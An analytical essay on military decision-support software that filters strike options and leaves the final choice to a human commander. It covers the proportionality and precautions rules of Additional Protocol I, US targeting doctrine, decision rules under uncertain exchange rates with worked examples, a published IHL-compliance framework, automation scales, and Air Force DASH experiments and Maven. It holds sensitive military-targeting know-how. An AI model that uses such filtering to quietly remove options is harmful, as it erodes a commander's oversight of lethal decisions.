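# Leaving the final choice among strike options to a human commander

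## What a commander must decide before a strike

Armed forces use decision-support systems to help plan attacks. This software analyses information and gives a person recommendations or options, but does not launch anything itself. Some designs discard every strike option that is worse than another and leave the choice among the rest to a human commander.

Suppose a commander wants to disable an enemy command post in the basement of an office building next to an apartment block. A planning system shows the commander three plans. In the first, one aircraft drops a heavy bomb from high altitude, which is the surest way to wreck the basement but would also bring down part of the apartment block. In the second, a small guided missile would leave the block almost untouched, but the radios in the basement might survive. In the third, two aircraft fly in low and put bombs through the basement wall.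 This would do nearly as much damage to the post as the heavy bomb and much less to the block, but it would bring the crews within range of air defences. Each plan beats each of the others in some respect. The system has also evaluated many other combinations of aircraft, weapon and hour that the commander never sees.

Rejecting a plan that would kill more civilians, achieve less and risk more aircrew than another takes no special wisdom, but what the commander contributes after that is much less clear. If none of the three remaining plans is better than the others, the commander's choice might be exactly the judgement that the law of war requires of people, or it might be little more than a tie-break. A commander who looks at three plans instead of three hundred may choose more carefully, or may simply trust what is on the screen.

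### The legal rules

The most important rules here come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, publishes the text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but American doctrine also treats proportionality as a principle of the law of war.

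Article 51(5)(b) sets out the proportionality rule. It bans an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, which would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, not by its actual results, and the rule sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch" one that would break this rule. If it becomes apparent only later that the attack would break the rule, Article 57(2)(b) requires it to be cancelled or suspended.

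Article 57(2)(a)(ii) separately requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid harming civilians and damaging civilian objects, or at least to keep both to a minimum. A lawyer can judge the proportionality of a single plan, but this duty constrains an attacker only when there are alternatives. Suppose a noon strike on a command post would kill six people in the street, and the post is valuable enough that those deaths would not be excessive. If a midnight strike would do the same damage to the post and kill nobody, and waiting is feasible, the attacker must wait. Similarly, under Article 57(3), when several military objectives offer "a similar military advantage", the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

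The noon strike is a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. A system that removes dominated options therefore automatically does part of what the precautions already require. The three plans on the commander's screen are harder to choose between. The small missile is expected to cause the least civilian harm, but it may leave the radios working. The word "feasible" does not settle how much military advantage an attacker must give up to use a method that is safer for civilians. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, a short reference entry, says that the practical meaning of these obligations remains controversial in many cases.

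The admissible set contains the options left after the system removes every option that is worse than another available one. The lawful set contains the options that pass the legal tests for an attack, each judged on its own. An option can belong to one set without belonging to the other. The heavy bomb may be admissible, because nothing else is as sure to destroy the post, and still be unlawful because the harm to the apartment block is excessive. A version of the low-level attack that takes the crews past a second missile battery for no gain is lawful, but the system removes it.

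The duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On a plain reading, that covers more than the officer who gives the final order. Narrowing three hundred options to three is planning, whether people or software do it, and in a headquarters without such software many people share that work.

### Where the choice falls in the targeting cycle

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for targeting across the US military services, divides the work into six phases. The phases need not run strictly in order, and staff often work on several at once.

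| Phase | Who does what | Strike options |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits | None yet |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts study the enemy's systems, vet possible targets and nominate them for a draft list | None yet; the issue is what to hit |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to a target's weak points and estimate the effects | Staff generate them |
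| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Planners assign forces and munitions; commanders review the plan and the target list | Planners compare them and commanders approve |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan in detail and carry out the attack | For fleeting targets, staff generate and compare options and obtain approval here |
| 6. Combat assessment | Staff judge the results and may recommend another attack | None, though the results feed the next round |

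Staff already discard some options in Phase 3. They identify the target's weak points, match weapons or other capabilities to them, and check whether each pairing is feasible. They rule out a weapon, even one that would work, if the force has no authority to use it in that country. For the remaining pairings, staff estimate the effects, and trained personnel estimate the collateral damage.

In phase 4 these results go to the planners. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the targeting team will normally need several weapon solutions for each target, "arranged in order of effectiveness", together with an estimate of the collateral damage from each type of weapon. The doctrine gives no formula for combining the effectiveness ranking with the estimates of civilian harm. Where civilians may die, it forbids deciding on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

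Different commanders approve different parts of a strike. The joint force commander, who heads the whole operation, approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets and normally hears a summary of the plan. Planners in the air, land or maritime component choose the aircraft and munitions, and the component's commander approves their choices. In a large planned campaign, the joint force commander may therefore never compare options such as a heavy bomb and a small missile.

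The scene with three plans on a screen fits the fast procedure better. For targets that turn up too late for the planned cycle, phase 5 contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the "target" step, staff check that the target is valid, work out engagement options and recommend one. Someone then selects an option, and the engagement needs approval before the strike. This one step covers generating, comparing and approving options, which the planned cycle spreads over two phases. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 3-31B*, a later manual that keeps the six-phase joint cycle, puts the planning horizon at days or weeks for planned targets and at hours for targets handled by the fast procedure. Staff in this procedure also recommend an option, which a system that only removes the worse options does not do.

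### Why the two sides have no common unit

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so the commander cannot subtract one from the other and take the plan with the best balance. Even within civilian harm, Article 51 groups deaths, injuries and damaged buildings together without a rate for converting one into another. On the military side, destroying the command post might leave an enemy brigade without orders for two days, but what that is worth depends on whether anyone intends to attack the brigade in that time. Staff can estimate how long the radios will be silent and how many residents are at home, but they cannot measure how many hours of silence justify one death.

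Civilian harm and military advantage can be compared even though they share no common unit. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to distinguish incommensurable things, which lack a common measure, from incomparable things, which cannot be ranked at all. Nobody has a unit for the enjoyment of watching television or of falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them. Similarly, a commander can see without a common unit that levelling a full apartment block to kill one sentry is excessive. The lack of a unit causes trouble only in closer cases.

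Every choice implies a rate at which the commander trades civilian harm for certainty. If the commander picks the heavy bomb, an observer can work out afterwards how much harm the commander accepted for the extra certainty. But the observer can't conclude from this that the commander held such a rate beforehand, or that the opposite choice would have been a mistake.

### Options on a par

Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. This sounds contradictory because an ordinary quantity, such as weight, can only be more than, less than or the same as another. Chang argues for a fourth relation with what she calls the small-improvement argument, which goes as follows for two of the plans.

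1. The commander knows the estimates for the heavy bomb (A) and the small missile (B) and, after full reflection, judges neither better than the other.
2. A planner finds a slightly different approach angle for the missile that spares a garden wall and changes nothing else. Call this plan B+. It is better than B.
3. B+ is still not better than A. A garden wall does not resolve a conflict between a surer hit and the lives of people next door.
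4. If A and B had been equally good, anything better than B would also have been better than A, so B+ would have beaten A. It does not.
5. Therefore A and B were not equally good, and neither was better.

This shows only that the three usual relations fail, not that a fourth holds, because A and B might be incomparable. According to Goodman, Chang replies that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the alternatives, which would make no sense if the alternatives could not be compared.

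A harder objection to answer is that A may really be better and the commander cannot tell, in which case sparing a wall would not settle the matter. Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone who has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and cares only about which is tastier to them, may find neither better, even after whipped cream is added to the pie. This reply is weaker for strikes, because a commander has no special authority over how much a civilian life counts, whereas a diner does have authority over what tastes good to them. Even if every estimate were exact, there may be a right answer that the commander fails to see. Parity between strike options is therefore a plausible reading of some hard cases, but the argument does not prove it.

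If parity does occur, software cannot represent it by giving each plan a single score. Suppose A is on a par with both B and B+, yet B+ is better than B. The program must score A above B, below it or equal to it, and if the scores are equal, B+ beats A. A program that only removes dominated options can drop B once B+ is available and keep both A and B+. But the options it keeps are not necessarily on a par. It would also keep a plan that kills fifty more people for a trifling gain in certainty, which hardly anyone would consider a close call. To remove plans like that, a system needs a range of exchange rates between deaths and certainty that its designers treat as reasonable.

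### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The arrangement described here is not an autonomous weapon, although the two share some problems. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Sensor readings that match a general target profile trigger the strike, so the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit or when. The definition covers mines and some air-defence guns, but not tools that aid human decisions.

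*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which carry out targeting decisions, from decision-support systems, which help a person make them. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

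A single machine can fall on either side of the line, depending on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the engagement to an operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. The three-plan system stays on the decision-support side as long as it launches nothing until the commander has chosen. Its main danger is therefore automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine does not show.

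## How a system builds a set of strike options none worse than another

A planning system can narrow three hundred strike plans to three through a fixed sequence of steps, most of which need only simple arithmetic. The result depends on the estimates that staff or software supply and on the permitted range of weights, a setting the commander may never see. This range defines which exchange rates between military advantage and civilian harm the system treats as reasonable.

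### From a long list to a short one

A system of this kind would work roughly as follows.

1. The software combines targets, aircraft, weapons and attack times into a list of possible strikes, and adds the option of not striking at all.
2. Staff or software estimate the military advantage and the civilian harm for each option.
3. The system applies the legal tests to each strike on its own. The strikes that pass form the lawful set.
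4. It removes every dominated option.
5. It compares the remaining options in pairs, at every exchange rate in the permitted range, and removes any option that some other option beats at all of them.
6. It passes whatever remains to the commander.

Step 4, which removes dominated options, is strictly unnecessary because those options would also lose in step 5. It is still worth keeping separate because, unlike step 5, it requires no view on how much military advantage a civilian life is worth.

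### A worked example

Suppose the list contains five strikes and the option of not striking. Staff have rated the military advantage of each option from 0 to 100 and estimated how many civilian deaths to expect. The figures are invented, and all five strikes pass the legal tests when judged one at a time. The system then calculates a score for each option:

score = advantage − w × expected deaths

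Here w is the number of advantage points that one expected death cancels out. The designers allow any w from 3 to 12.

| Option | Advantage | Expected deaths | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 8 | Score at w = 12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 72 | 42 | 18 | Stays |
| B | 70 | 4 | 58 | 38 | 22 | Stays |
| C | 50 | 1 | 47 | 42 | 38 | Stays |
| D | 60 | 5 | 45 | 20 | 0 | Goes: B dominates it |
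| E | 95 | 10 | 65 | 15 | −25 | Goes: A beats it at every w |
| No strike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes: C beats it at every w |

B dominates D because it achieves more and kills fewer people. No option dominates E, because E offers the most military advantage on the list. But compared with A, E gains five points and causes four more deaths. That would be worthwhile only if each death cancelled less than 1.25 points, which is far below the permitted range.

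Among the other three strikes, A beats C when w is below 8, A beats B when w is below 10, and B beats C when w is below about 6.7. Above each threshold, the order of that pair reverses. Each of the three therefore beats each of the others somewhere in the range, so the system has no basis for removing any of them.

Each option's score changes in a straight line as w changes, so an option that is ahead of another at both w = 3 and w = 12 is ahead everywhere in between. The system therefore only has to compare each pair at the two ends of the range. Three hundred options make 44,850 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

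The final set can only be as good as the list of options the system starts with. If nobody had thought of A, E would have stayed in the set, because it beats B when w is below about 4.2 and beats C when w is below 5. The commander would then be offered a strike that would probably kill ten people, only because the planners had missed one that would probably kill six.

The system also drops "no strike", because C scores higher at any w below 50. This is a defect, because the law of armed conflict forbids some attacks but does not require a commander to carry out the rest. A commander might refuse all three strikes for reasons the table leaves out, such as better intelligence arriving within the hour. Giving "no strike" zero advantage and zero deaths also assumes that leaving the enemy alone changes nothing, when it could make things better or worse. The simple remedy is to keep "no strike"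 on the screen whatever its score.

### Lawful options and admissible options

D and E are in the lawful set but not in the admissible set, because a better lawful option is available in each case.

Comparing strikes with each other cannot establish that any of them is acceptable, because every option on a list may be excessive. For example, one way of attacking a lone sentry in a crowded market might offer 20 points of advantage and 12 expected deaths, and another 10 points and 11 deaths. The first scores higher when w is below 10 and the second when w is above 10, so neither scores higher across the whole range. If these were the only options, both would be admissible, and one could even describe them as on a par. But both would be excessive on any sensible view.

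The system should apply the legal tests before it compares options, so that an unlawful strike can never eliminate a lawful one. Suppose the permitted range runs only from 3 to 7, A beats both B and C at every rate in it, and A uses a weapon that the commander's state has given up by treaty. If the system compares first, it removes B and C because A beats them, then removes A under the treaty test, and the commander receives an empty list. If it tests first, it removes only A. B and C both stay, because B is ahead for most of the range and C is ahead near the top.

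### Two rules for deciding what stays

The idea of keeping every option that is not worse than another comes from the theory of choice. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes the best option, which must be at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which only has to be no worse than any other. The difference matters to Sen because people often have to choose before they have finished judging. His example is a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. Neither haystack is best, but both are maximal, and choosing either would be better than starving.

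Theorists of uncertainty have developed two rules for deciding which options to keep. The statistician Peter Walley's maximality rule removes an option only if a single rival beats it under every set of assumptions considered reasonable. The philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rule is stricter and keeps an option only if it is best under at least one of those sets. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), a mathematical study of such rules, points out that both reduce to ordinary maximising when there is only one set of assumptions, but are otherwise fundamentally different.

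The commander sees A, B and C under maximality but only A and C under E-admissibility, because no value of w makes B the best option. B beats A only when w is above 10, and beats C only when w is below 6.7.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) has a very similar example. Someone knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and must choose among six bets, one of which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin falls. At every probability in the range, some other bet is better than this safe one, so E-admissibility rules it out. But no single bet is better across the whole range, so maximality keeps it.

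Walley and Levi wrote about uncertain probabilities, whereas w is an uncertain exchange rate, but the same mathematics applies. Dividing a strike's score by 1 + w gives a weighted average of the advantage and the negative of the deaths, with weights that add up to one. An expected value over two possible states of the world has the same form.

Troffaes offers an argument for the stricter rule. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20% and 80%, gives an expected 2.4 however the coin falls, which is more than the safe bet's 2.35. So perhaps the safe bet should not count as a good choice. The same argument works against B, because tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C gives the same expected advantage as B, 70, with 3.5 expected deaths instead of 4. No lottery can be better in this way than an option that passes Levi's rule.

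I find this less convincing for strikes than for bets.

 

Nobody would defend a strike by saying that a coin chose it, and the 3.5 deaths are only an average of one death and six. Without coin tosses, B is attractive because it is never more than 16 points below the top score across the permitted range of w, while A can fall short by 20 and C by 25. A commander who is unsure about w and wants to avoid a bad mistake could reasonably pick B, the one strike that Levi's rule leaves out.

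The admissible set here is the set of maximal options. Troffaes uses "admissible" more loosely, for any option that is not dominated, a definition that would also include E and "no strike".

Other rules give different lists. Interval dominance removes an option only if its highest score anywhere in the range is below some rival's lowest score. It would keep E, whose highest score is 65, even though A beats E at every w. Choosing the option with the highest worst-case score leaves only C, and choosing the one with the highest best-case score leaves only A. Troffaes notes that these last two rules usually pick a single option even when the chooser knows nothing about the probabilities. Another rule, which researchers have tried in a wildfire game, keeps every option whose score is close enough to the highest score.

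Computing time is unlikely to determine which rule to use. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, compared a new method for finding maximal options with two older ones on randomly generated problems, and the new method was faster in every scenario. Troffaes had earlier suggested using interval dominance as a quick first pass, but in the 2019 tests this helped only one of the three methods.

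### Changing the range

If the designers set w between 3 and 7 instead of between 3 and 12, A beats every other option at every permitted rate, and the commander sees only A. If they set it between 9 and 12, with the same strikes and estimates, the commander sees only C.

In this example, the commander has a choice only if the range includes 8, the rate at which A and C tie. B stays on the list only if the range extends from about 6.7 or lower to 10 or higher.

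Whoever sets the range can therefore remove the commander's choice without looking at any strike. An official who sets the range at 3 to 7, months before an operation, has in effect chosen A over C. The commander sees only one plan and cannot tell that a slightly wider range would have produced more.

There is a good legal argument for using a range of values for w. Bohrer writes in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels* that reasonable commanders often differ in how much weight they give to the competing considerations, even when the facts are fairly clear. Using a single w would imply that most of those commanders are mistaken. The designer still has to decide where the range should end. The designer could ask experienced commanders and use the spread of their answers, but then someone has to decide which answers are too extreme to count. Inferring the range from past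 strikes is also possible, but that would build any past mistakes into the system.

A senior commander could set the range instead. *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-combat experiment on using methods that weigh several criteria to pass a commander's intent down the chain of command. Something similar for strikes would at least let a person who knows the operation set the range. It would also move part of the choice from the commander at the screen to that commander's superior.

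### Why a range is only one model of parity

A range of weights can reproduce the pattern in Chang's small-improvement argument, but a single score per option cannot. If planners raise C's advantage to 51 points, the improved C scores higher than the original at every w, but A still scores higher than the improved C when w is low and lower when w is high.

Even so, the range does not really explain parity. At any particular w, the system ranks A and C like any other pair of numbers, and they count as on a par only because different permitted values of w rank them differently. If Chang is right that parity can survive full knowledge, there may be no correct w to find. But the range would look the same if there were one correct w that nobody had identified, or if half of all reasonable commanders firmly believed in 4 and the other half in 11.

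*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn something about the right standard, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard. The difference matters when designers try to improve the system. If w is merely uncertain, more data should narrow its range, and a good enough system would end up with one w and usually one strike. If w is indeterminate, more data would only show what past commanders did, and designers who narrowed the range to a single value would be inventing a standard and presenting it as a discovery.

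Dobbe and colleagues also extend the idea of parity from one person's choice to groups with different interests and unequal power. They argue that specifying a system then becomes a political matter that mathematics alone cannot settle. Civilians near a target have an obvious stake in the value of w, but they are unlikely to take part in setting it.

The model is also too sensitive to the exact limits of the range. With a range from 3 to 8, C stays because it ties with A at 8, but with a range from 3 to 7.99, the model drops it. Nobody can judge a reasonable exchange rate that precisely. The formula also assumes that the sixth death cancels as much military advantage as the first, and that one number can represent that advantage. To include the danger to aircrew, the designers would need a second exchange rate with its own range, and more options would probably remain.

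### When the estimates are wrong

So far we have assumed that the estimates of advantage and deaths are exact, which they never are in practice. Suppose C would really cause three deaths instead of one. A and B would then both beat C at every permitted w, so C should not be on the list, but the commander might choose it because it looks so safe for civilians.

Errors can also hide a good option. Suppose the system estimates five deaths from D, but the true figure is two, perhaps because the software does not account for a nearby workshop closing at night. With two deaths, D would be the best option for any w between 7.5 and 10, but the system removes it because B dominates it on the wrong estimate. This error is harder for a commander to deal with than a suspicious option on the screen, because the commander cannot question an option that is missing unless the system also lets the commander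 look through what it removed.

A single mistake can affect every option, such as a wrong estimate of how many people live in the area. Multiplying all the expected deaths by the same number has the same effect as multiplying w by that number. If the true death tolls were three times the estimates, a range of 3 to 12 for w would be equivalent to a range of 9 to 36 on the original figures, and only C would remain. If the true tolls were half the estimates, only A would remain. In both cases the commander would see three options and believe the choice was open, although correct figures would have left only one.

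A more cautious system could give each estimate as a range too, and remove an option only if it loses for every combination of plausible estimates and permitted weights. If D might cause from two to five deaths, it would stay. The drawback is a longer list, and with poor intelligence the system might remove hardly any options.

### A published framework

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes how a machine could apply the law of targeting by itself. The design is hypothetical, but a commander could use parts of it separately, for instance to get advice on proportionality. It shows what the steps above might look like in software, and how easily such a design can leave out the commander's final choice.

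The framework first generates the available "decisions", each of which combines a target, a weapon, ammunition and a method of delivery. A filter removes any decision that aims directly at people or objects that the law protects. The system then predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and their probabilities. It rates each result for military advantage and for civilian welfare, and averages the ratings, weighted by probability.

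Five tests follow, which the system can run in parallel:

- If several targets offer a similar military advantage, has the system chosen the one that endangers civilians least?
- Is the civilian harm proportionate to the military advantage?
- Does the decision keep civilian harm to a minimum?
- Does it reach the minimum levels that the commander has set as goals?
- Does it comply with weapons treaties and the state's other obligations?

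A decision has to pass all five tests. The system then ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage. If none remain, Zurek and colleagues conclude that no attack can both meet the commander's goals and comply with the law.

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a companion paper by the same researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, gives the clearest version of the proportionality test. An attack passes if harm divided by advantage is no greater than a threshold, p. The 2023 paper prints a different version, in which a higher military advantage makes an attack harder to justify, but this is presumably a mistake.

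With p at 0.1, A, B, C and D from the worked example pass, while E narrowly fails. This is the same as checking whether a strike scores at least zero, the score for "no strike", when the exchange rate w is 10. The framework therefore needs a single rate where the law leaves room for disagreement. Zurek and colleagues imagine enemy commanders meeting in a museum full of art or in a hotel with civilians inside, and accept that equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack. A range for p would reflect that disagreement better. If the range were 0.06 to 0.1, B and C would pass and E would fail across all of it, while A and D would go to a human as contested cases.

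The harm-minimisation test is a bigger obstacle to leaving the commander a choice. In the version by Kwik and colleagues, it selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. C has a ratio of 0.02, compared with 0.057 for B and 0.067 for A, so only C remains and there are no alternatives to rank by military advantage.

The minimisation test can even rule out every option. Suppose the commander requires at least 60 points of advantage. C falls short, but A and B still fail the minimisation test because C has a better ratio. On the formulas as printed, the system would find no lawful attack that meets the goal, although B meets it and is proportionate. Running the minimisation test last, only on strikes that have passed every other test, would avoid this and select B.

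Averaging over possible results also fails to distinguish a certain single death from a 1% chance of a hundred deaths, because both count as one expected death. The framework considers only results with a reasonable chance of occurring, so a cut-off of 2% would exclude the possible hundred deaths. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), a later position paper on the same problem, discusses how to include the uncertainty of attacks in the evaluation.

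Other published models calculate proportionality differently. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a working paper by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers, proposes a weighting model for decision support. Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, uses tables of rules instead of a ratio. Each table assigns a verdict of proportionate or disproportionate to combinations of civilian deaths, injuries, damage to objects and military advantage. This avoids a fixed exchange rate between harm and military advantage, but someone still has to decide the verdicts.

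In Zurek and colleagues' framework, the commander sets the goals, decides which tests to delegate, and remains legally responsible however much the machine does. People also determine how the system rates advantage and harm. A commander can make the ratings directly, experts can write formulas for them, or human annotators can label examples from which a machine-learning model learns to predict them. Zurek and colleagues regard this rating as the most controversial part of their approach, and they leave open whether such indirect influence amounts to human control. The commander does not make a final choice among the lawful strikes. A designer could turn the framework into a decision-support system by removing the ranking and showing the remaining options to a human, but unless the minimisation test also changed, the human would usually see only one option.

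## Military systems that already offer commanders options

No armed force has publicly described a fielded system that computes an admissible set. The closest public examples are planning tools that the US Air Force has tested since 2025, but those tools rank the options instead of only removing the worse ones. The software that American and Israeli forces have used in war mostly helps them find and prioritize targets. That affects which strikes a commander considers, but it is a different task from comparing ways to carry out one strike.

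### A scale of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a decision a computer takes over. They were studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles, though the computer scientist Noel Sharkey later adapted the scale to weapons. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the familiar version, which condenses an original table three pages long. For the strike on the command post, its middle levels would look roughly like this:

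| Level | What the computer does | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers every option | All 300 plans |
| 3 | "Narrows the selection down to a few" | The heavy bomb, the small missile and the low-level attack |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Only the low-level attack |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The low-level attack and a button that launches it |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless a person vetoes it in time | The low-level attack and a countdown |
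| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A report that the attack has begun |

A system that gives the commander a set of admissible options to choose from is normally at level 3. At level 4, the commander can still refuse the plan but has to ask for an alternative. At level 6, a commander who is busy with something else has in effect agreed to the strike.

A commander doesn't always have more control at level 3 than at level 4, despite the order of the numbering. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. A level 4 system that recommends one plan but lets the commander browse the other 299 may give the commander more control than a level 3 system that shows three and hides the rest.

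The level can also change without anyone redesigning the software. In the worked example, narrowing the permitted range of weights cut the commander's list from three strikes to one, so the same program could be at level 3 in one operation and level 4 in the next.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to describe a single step in a decision, and Johnson and colleagues complain that people later applied it to whole systems. Discarding 297 plans is a separate step from choosing among the remaining three, and a system that discards them without asking or telling anyone performs that step at level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

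### Matching weapons to targets in DASH-2

The Air Force runs experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, software teams watch military crews at work, write tools for one part of the job, and then compare crews who use the tools with crews who don't. DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas in July 2025 with six companies and one military team. The task was to choose a weapon system for an already identified target.

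DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes AI tools that gave battle managers a ranked list of available weapons to choose from, often with reasons for the ranking. This puts the tools somewhere between levels 3 and 4, because the person sees several options but also sees which one the software ranks highest.

The published figures on speed and quantity do not agree. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads the experiments, says the software produced 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds. The human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. By those numbers, the software was about 120 times faster and produced a little over three times as many options.

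The official release, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), gives a time of under ten seconds and reports that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, while Breaking Defense (2025) put the figure at about 400 times.

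The figure of 400 probably comes from Claude's numbers. Sixteen minutes for three plans is 320 seconds per plan, and eight seconds for ten plans is 0.8 seconds per plan. Claude's numbers also imply three times as many options, while the official release gives a figure of 30 times as many. No public account explains the difference. Claude may have been describing a single problem, or the options a tool displayed, while the official figure may count every option the tools generated.

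Claude also said that not all the machine's plans were viable, such as one that relies on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The Department of War says the software was about as accurate as people, which is compatible with Claude's remark, since people make mistakes too. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

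In a system that removes dominated options, a mistake like this could also hide the better weapon. If the software ignores the cloud, an infrared-guided bomb may look both more accurate and safer for civilians than a satellite-guided one, and the software would then remove the satellite-guided bomb from the list. With hundreds of options per problem, errors will make some bad options look excellent, and those are the ones most likely to reach the commander.

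More encouragingly, software can lengthen the list of options at the start. DASH-2 included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools, which Air Force crews know less well than their own aircraft. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft for some tasks, when a satellite might do the job without endangering the aircraft. A longer list may matter more than speed, because filtering the options later cannot add one that nobody thought of.

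### What "viable" measured in DASH-3

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved from choosing weapons to planning whole courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official article by Henley, reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human crews took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

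Henley does not give the scoring rules. According to Ohlund, the software considered risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and the route. None of these is a legal test. Ohlund's example is a bomber that can approach by several routes, each with different dangers and support needs, such as refuelling, though "risk" could also include the risk to civilians. Nothing in the published results shows that anyone scored the plans for proportionality or expected civilian harm, so a plan could count as viable and still be unlawful.

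The organisers also could not fully include weather in the simulation, so they announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2.

The comparison with humans is also less fair than it looks, because 97% is the best tool's score. Ohlund gave further caveats in an interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, published by Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the company with the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software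 could use.

The result is good evidence that software can keep track of many unfamiliar facts when people are overloaded, but weaker evidence that the same tools would have beaten experienced planners at familiar work. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out. The tools date from 2025, though, and newer ones are probably better.

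Some participants did more than choose from a list. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. This is a larger role than a person has at level 3, because someone who edits a plan can create an option the software did not offer.

Other DASH experiments came closer to addressing the legal and moral side of the choice. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* says that DASH-1, in April 2025, dealt with which actions against an adversary or other entity were "possible, permissible and desirable". The article does not explain what counted as permissible. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the work should help future leaders decide where to limit the machine's role in ethical decisions, but that it had not yet reached that point.

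In a later experiment, the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may attack, changed while the crews were working. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that crews now have to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". An admissible set is supposed to leave this kind of decision to the commander. Henley gives no figures on how well the crews chose.

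### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that the company Palantir supplies to the US military. Unlike the DASH tools, it has been used in a war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes its two main parts. One is a set of algorithms that detect people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. The other is a single display that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text, so that staff can follow a possible target and study its routine movements.

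In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven identified and prioritized targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, provided "an additional reasoning layer". Most of this work belongs to phase 2 of the targeting cycle, in which analysts develop and nominate targets, but a priority list can still affect the legal choice later. If it ranks targets only by military value, the top target may be the one that endangers civilians most, even though Article 57(3) may require the commander to attack a target of similar value that endangers them less.

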